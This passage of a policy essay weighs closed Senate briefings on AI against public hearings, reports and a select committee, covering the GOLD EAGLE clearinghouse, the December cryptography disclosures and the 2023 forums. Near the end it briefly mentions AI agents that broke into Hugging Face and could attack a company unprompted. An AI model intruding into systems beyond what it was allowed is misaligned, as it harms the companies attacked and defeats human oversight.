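The order also created the clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE. AI models can find such flaws quickly, and several companies may scan the same program and report the same problem. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. The White House said it had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but did not name the companies taking part.

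One obvious problem for GOLD EAGLE by September was that the protection from lawsuits that companies rely on when they share information about cyberattacks, provided by a 2015 law, was due to expire on September 30. Protect Democracy quoted a senior administration official as saying that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The stopgap bill that the Senate passed in August would have extended the protection only until December 11.

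The order also provided no new funds, and the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested any for it in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service. It was unclear how the government would pay for the tools it had promised to states and local authorities. A rural water utility with no security staff may need someone to install a patch for it, which costs more than sending the patch out.

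These problems were public, and senators could have asked about them at an open hearing. Only officials knew which serious flaws remained unpatched, which hospitals or utilities had received access to frontier models, and whether foreign governments were already using AI against American infrastructure.

### The December cryptography disclosures

In the first week of December it became clear that AI could also threaten the cryptography that protects the internet. On December 2 the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer, post-quantum encryption standards, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). These standards use mathematics meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break much of the older cryptography.

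The reason became public three days later, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies brought their own switch to those standards forward to the first half of 2027.

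Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It agreed that there was no immediate threat.

A mathematical weakness can be harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. A company can usually patch a mistake in its program, but if the underlying method is weak, every system that uses it may have to switch to another. Switching also doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and may later be able to read.

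The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That ruled out one of the most worrying possibilities, but a bank or hospital still could not tell which of its other systems were exposed.

The case for secrecy is strong here. Naming an algorithm would tell other people with capable models where to look, and two companies had already found weaknesses independently. The companies and the NSA also gave the public the most useful information, which was that a problem existed and which standards to adopt. The administration could have handled its testing framework similarly, by publishing the procedures and keeping the tests secret.

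The discovery also bears on Schumer's first question. The companies made it with unreleased models, and the government learned of it because the companies chose to report it. Senators could reasonably ask whether the NSA's own tests would have revealed what those models could do. They would need a classified briefing to learn which algorithms are affected, how many government systems still use them, and whether China or another country has found the same weaknesses.

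## Whether closed briefings are a good way to inform the Senate about AI

Officials could have answered some of Schumer's questions, such as what American intelligence knew about chip smuggling, only in a secure room. It is less certain how much senators would have learned there or what they would have done with it. The best evidence comes from 2023, when Schumer was majority leader and could arrange briefings himself. He held three on AI for all senators, followed them with nine closed forums, and helped write a 2024 policy roadmap, very little of which became law.

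That experience suggests that closed briefings are useful for a few subjects but a poor substitute for published information and regular questioning of officials.

### The three briefings of 2023

In a June 2023 letter to their colleagues, Schumer, fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds announced three senators-only sessions on AI (Schumer, Young and colleagues, 2023). The first would cover what AI could already do, and another would cover where the technology was heading and how the United States could keep its lead. The only classified session would cover how the Defense Department and intelligence agencies used AI and what they knew about its use by adversaries.

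Fox News' *Senate to receive classified brief on AI threats and national security* listed five speakers for the July 11 briefing: Avril Haines, the intelligence director; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office; Trey Whitworth, the head of the agency that analyzes satellite imagery; and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They were well placed to discuss weapons and spying. The government did not yet have a unit for testing companies' models, so the briefing is only a partial precedent for the one Schumer wanted in 2026.

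It is unclear how many senators came. Defense Daily reported about 70, but Rounds, who helped organize the session, told Fox News (2023) that it was 59. The higher figure may be from the earlier, unclassified briefing. On the morning of July 11, Schumer said on the Senate floor that close to 70 senators had attended "the last one", according to the Congressional Record (2023). Even 59 is a good turnout for an optional session on a technical subject.

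The last briefing, on July 26, covered the future of AI. *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing* lists its speakers as Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, Sethuraman Panchanathan, who led the National Science Foundation, and Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Scientists like these often lecture publicly on such topics, and there was no obvious security reason to keep this session or the opening one private.

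### What senators said they had learned

Several senators said the classified briefing had taught them something specific about defense. Tim Kaine of Virginia told Fox News he had a "more granular understanding of capacities we have, capacities they have", meaning the United States and China. Rounds thought the session had alerted colleagues who did not specialize in the subject to how deeply the military already relied on AI. Gary Peters of Michigan, who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, said he had learned a lot and that it was surely informing the committee's discussions.

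Others described a much more basic briefing. Markwayne Mullin, an Oklahoma Republican, said it was at a "30,000-foot level" and "more of an introduction", according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. Heinrich told reporters that chatbots predict what a good answer would sound like and are not built to tell the truth. Elizabeth Warren made a similar point. Both may have known this already, but if officials spent much of a classified session explaining how chatbots work, they used scarce time on something any senator could have learned from a public talk.

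Senators who heard the same officials drew different conclusions. Chris Coons of Delaware left "more concerned than ever" and convinced that the Senate had to legislate. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, felt good about the country's position. Mullin warned against overreacting, and Mike Lee of Utah worried that regulation could squelch the technology. Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, was not opposed to regulation but said he did not know enough about AI to understand "what it is we're trying to regulate."

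Senators were still less divided along party lines after the 2023 AI briefing than after the 2025 briefings on Iran and the boat strikes. Young, a Republican, said he was reassured that members of the Biden administration were taking the risks seriously. AI was not yet a partisan subject, and no upcoming vote forced senators to take sides. A briefing in September 2026 would have been less likely to get that reception, because it would have come a few weeks before an election and after the president had called the fears a hoax.

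### From the forums to one law

Schumer told reporters after the July 11 briefing that legislation would take "not years, and not days and weeks, but months" (Akin Gump, *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings*, 2023). That fall he held nine AI Insight Forums, private meetings where senators and their staff could hear outside experts debate topics ranging from jobs and copyright to elections. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums* that the experts discussed "doomsday scenarios" on the morning of the last day and national security that afternoon.

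The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer, Heinrich, Young and Rounds, published its roadmap in May 2024, ten months after the classified briefing. Its best-known recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defense AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year, a figure that some news reports wrongly gave as a three-year total. The senators also supported funding for the government's testing of AI systems and the Commerce Department's monitoring of export controls, both of which Schumer would ask about in 2026.

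The roadmap was a guide for committees and proposed no specific legislation (The Washington Times, 2024). *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) describes a mostly poor reaction, with praise from some industry figures, including IBM's chief executive. About two months later, the Commerce and Homeland Security committees took up AI bills. Schumer called the move important progress in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts To Advance Vital Bipartisan Artificial*.

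Most of the proposals died when that Congress ended. Hickok and Rotenberg list bills that had support from both parties but did not become law. The bills would have protected elections from deceptive AI, made political advertisers disclose their use of AI, set safeguards for high-risk systems and protected personal data.

In February 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its tracker of federal AI legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes publishing sexually exploitative images of people without their consent a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of being notified. It fits the roadmap's recommendation to consider legislation on such images, including deepfakes. But Ted Cruz was the Senate sponsor, and the bill passed after Republicans had taken control of the chamber, so Schumer's forums probably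 deserve little credit for it.

In the roadmap, the four senators encouraged the executive branch to give Congress timely and continuing updates on its AI activities, including the results of studies. Schumer was then majority leader and a Democrat was president, so it was a good time to make those updates a legal requirement. But two years later, in 2026, Schumer had to ask for the information in a press statement.

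### The case for closed sessions

Officials can discuss some subjects only in secret, such as an unpatched flaw in a water utility's software or a source inside a Chinese company. Kaine's remark about American and Chinese capabilities suggests that the 2023 briefers gave senators this kind of detail. In 2026 officials could also have explained how a particular model behaved in classified tests, which would have helped senators more than another general warning.

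Another argument for closed briefings, classified or not, is that people speak more candidly in them. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Upcoming Second Bipartisan AI Insight*, Schumer described the discussions at the opening forum as "candid, unvarnished, direct". Experts and executives may admit doubts in private that they would hide from investors or a rival's lawyers. Senators can ask what a model is without worrying that an opponent will use the question in a campaign ad. Some senators need this privacy less, since Rubio and Mullin were willing to tell reporters how little they knew, but admitting ignorance in a hallway is easier than displaying it for five minutes at a televised hearing.

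An all-senators session also gives both parties the same facts at the same time. When defense officials briefed only Republicans on the boat strikes in October 2025, Democrats spent the following days arguing about who had been admitted. Shared information makes it harder for Coons or Lee to dismiss the other's evidence as rumor, though it will not make them agree about regulation.

The closed process of 2023 and 2024 produced some agreement. Two Republicans and two Democrats signed a 31-page document covering subjects on which the parties often fight, such as elections and civil rights. They might have found it harder to agree if every early exchange had been public. They also avoided many of the hardest choices by leaving the bills to committees.

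### Hickok and Rotenberg's criticism

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, together with the youth group Encode Justice, wrote to Schumer in June 2023, when the briefings had just begun, to object to his approach. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," they wrote. They supported his effort to write bipartisan legislation, but they wanted public hearings, the release of the briefing materials, and a place for people harmed by badly designed AI systems. They repeated the criticism on November 30, 2026, the day before Senate Democrats voted on their leader.

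Their complaint about the lack of a record is largely right. The working group did publish a list of more than 150 participants with links to their written statements, so the public can see who attended the forums and what position many of them took. But the Senate released no comprehensive account of the discussions, and the public cannot tell from written statements which claims another expert challenged or how a chief executive answered an awkward question. The public has even less from the classified briefing, only a few remarks that senators made on their way out, so nobody outside can check whether the officials' forecasts about China were correct.

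Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that the forums gave technology executives "extraordinary access" to senators. The working group says it sought a wide range of participants, including labor unions, civil rights leaders and academics. Both can be true, because a chief executive whose company may build a factory in a senator's state can have more influence than a professor even with less speaking time.

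Holding briefings in public would not necessarily reduce executives' access to senators. The witnesses at a public Senate committee hearing in May 2025 included Sam Altman of OpenAI, the chief executives of the chip company AMD and the computing company CoreWeave, and the president of Microsoft. Executives have access because senators want to hear from them, in public as well as in private. But critics can listen to an open hearing and send senators a rebuttal the same afternoon.

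The complaint about executives applies less to Schumer's 2026 request, which was to hear from government officials. The risk there is that senators would hear only the administration's view. Officials working for a president who calls loss of control a hoax might say little about it, and no outside expert would be in the room to notice the omission.

Finally, Hickok and Rotenberg argue that the closed sessions built no public support, because without open hearings the press and the public understood little about the proposals or the need to act. They point out that the roadmap mentions data centers only once. Data centers have since become one of the most contested AI issues, and in 2026 voters favored restrictions on them in 46 of 47 local ballot measures. Residents living next to one could have warned senators early, but the backlash was much smaller in 2023, and even an open hearing on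 AI might not have covered it.

### Why the bills failed

Schumer blamed Senate Republicans for the failure to pass AI legislation. In December 2024 he said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to finish it by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans abandoned more than a year of work after the election (Axios, 2024). He described his talks with Johnson as productive and said they were continuing. Hickok and Rotenberg acknowledge his explanation but think the closed meetings contributed to the failure.

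The timing supports Schumer's explanation. Republicans had just won the White House and both chambers of Congress, and by waiting a few weeks they could write AI legislation on their own terms or write none. They would have had that incentive no matter how open the earlier meetings had been. Axios also found that the mood in Congress had shifted from urgency to a hands-off approach. But Schumer was blaming his own failure on the party that had just beaten him, and he had left the hardest negotiations until after an election his party might lose.

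Events since then suggest that public ignorance was not the main obstacle. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Just 9% were more excited than concerned. The warnings of September 2026 then dominated the news for weeks, but Congress still went home without passing a safety law. Senators disagreed about mandatory testing and state laws, and better-informed voters would not have resolved those disagreements.

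The one bill that passed lends some support to Hickok and Rotenberg's argument. Almost anyone can understand why a person would want a fake nude image taken down, and few politicians would defend leaving it up. Rules for testing high-risk systems are much harder to explain, so their supporters had more to gain from public hearings.

Delay probably hurt Schumer's effort to pass AI legislation more than secrecy did. In July 2023 he promised a timetable of months, but the roadmap did not appear until May 2024, and the committees considered bills that summer, a few months before the election. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats held 51 seats, so he needed Republican votes at any stage. He might have had a better chance of getting them in the fall of 2023, when senators of both parties were still saying AI was not a partisan issue. The forums took up that fall, but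 committees could have held public hearings and drafted bills at the same time.

None of this proves that an earlier bill would have passed if the 2023 meetings had been open. The same Congress failed to pass many bills that had public hearings.

### What senators can learn by using AI

A briefing cannot make up for a lack of practical experience with AI. In 2023 the Senate allowed staff to use chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 the office that runs the Senate's computer systems approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for use with official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Each employee could get a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

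The Senate has been slower to approve other tools. Roll Call (2026) reported that its sergeant at arms said in April that her cybersecurity team was assessing the risks of about 40 more, and that she requested $2.8 million for licenses in the next budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that in August, House staff could use Anthropic's Claude for official work but Senate staff could not. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted two of Anthropic's models by order, and a Senate aide writing to the department about them had no approved way to try Anthropic's products at work.

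This gap is easy to exaggerate, since Senate staff could use systems from OpenAI and Google, which are among the leading developers, and anyone can open a personal account at home. How staff use the tools matters more. The March notice said that Copilot could see only the information a user put into a prompt and would not search Senate email or shared folders by itself. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that an aide who uses Copilot to polish a memo gets little sense of what an AI agent is like. The models that broke into Hugging Face were acting as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves and decide what to open next.

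Senators' own use of AI appears to be modest. Tommy Tuberville of Alabama talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives and compares it to sitting with an expert, although he admits the answers may not be completely correct. Warren looks up demographic information. Someone who knows AI mainly as a way to look things up could reasonably find it hard to believe that it might attack a company without being told to.

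Learning about AI from AI also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies that build these tools are the ones Congress may decide to regulate. A Republican aide told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help write the questions. Even if the chatbot is unbiased, an aide who relies on its list of witnesses may never notice who is missing.

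Even regular users would not see everything that matters, because companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests and keep some of their strongest models to themselves. Officials who test models before release may see what those models can do without the usual safeguards. Senators might learn more from an hour in a secure room watching these officials demonstrate an agent finding its way through a practice network than from several hours of slides. The Senate could also let more staff try agents on harmless public data, which would help them ask better questions.

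### Other ways to inform the Senate

Public hearings are the most obvious alternative. Anyone can read the transcript, and a senator can quote an official's words back to them months later. A hearing would be a good place to ask the administration why it has not published its testing framework. But only one committee's members ask questions, each has a few minutes, and some use the time to make a speech. An official can also refuse to answer by saying the subject is classified.

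Hickok and Rotenberg point to the 9/11 Commission as proof that public hearings can work even for national security. Rotenberg testified before it in 2003 on how to prevent terrorism while protecting privacy. The example is a good one, but it does not show that openness is enough, because the commission also read classified documents and interviewed officials in private before publishing its findings. It had its own staff and more than a year to work. The Senate could combine public and private questioning on a smaller scale by holding a public hearing and then moving to a secure room for the answers officials could not give in public.

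A written report with a classified annex would suit much of what Schumer wanted to know. The public part could name the companies in the reviews and explain how officials make decisions, and the annex could hold the test results. Aides without clearances, who make up most of a senator's staff, could read the public part and compare it with later reports, and outside researchers could point out mistakes. Officials would also have to decide, page by page, what they needed to keep secret.

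The five Democrats who wrote to the administration in August asked for an answer in roughly this form and are not known to have received one. Congress could instead require the report by law, perhaps in the annual defense bill. The administration would still write it, and could put embarrassing facts in the annex or deliver it late. An annual report would also go out of date quickly, since companies release new models every few weeks or months. A short quarterly update would be more useful, and senators could then ask questions about it in a briefing.

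Several Democrats have proposed a select or joint committee, which could follow up in a way that a report or briefing can't. Its staff could obtain clearances, get to know the people who run the tests, and notice when an official's story changed. The 2023 working group showed why such a body might help, since its four members formed it partly because AI fits no single committee. But the group had no subpoena power, and after it published the roadmap, the existing committees had to do the remaining work.

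Existing chairs would resist giving up authority over AI to a new committee, and a joint committee would probably have to let them keep writing the bills. Most senators would also depend on a few colleagues for classified information, as they already do with the Intelligence Committee. Briefings for all senators would therefore still be useful before an important vote, and the new committee's staff would help decide which officials to invite and what to ask them.

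The main advantage of a closed briefing over the alternatives is speed. If the administration agreed, officials could brief all 100 senators within days on the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5. A select committee would take months to hire and clear its staff. A public hearing on which algorithms are weak could help people trying to exploit them.
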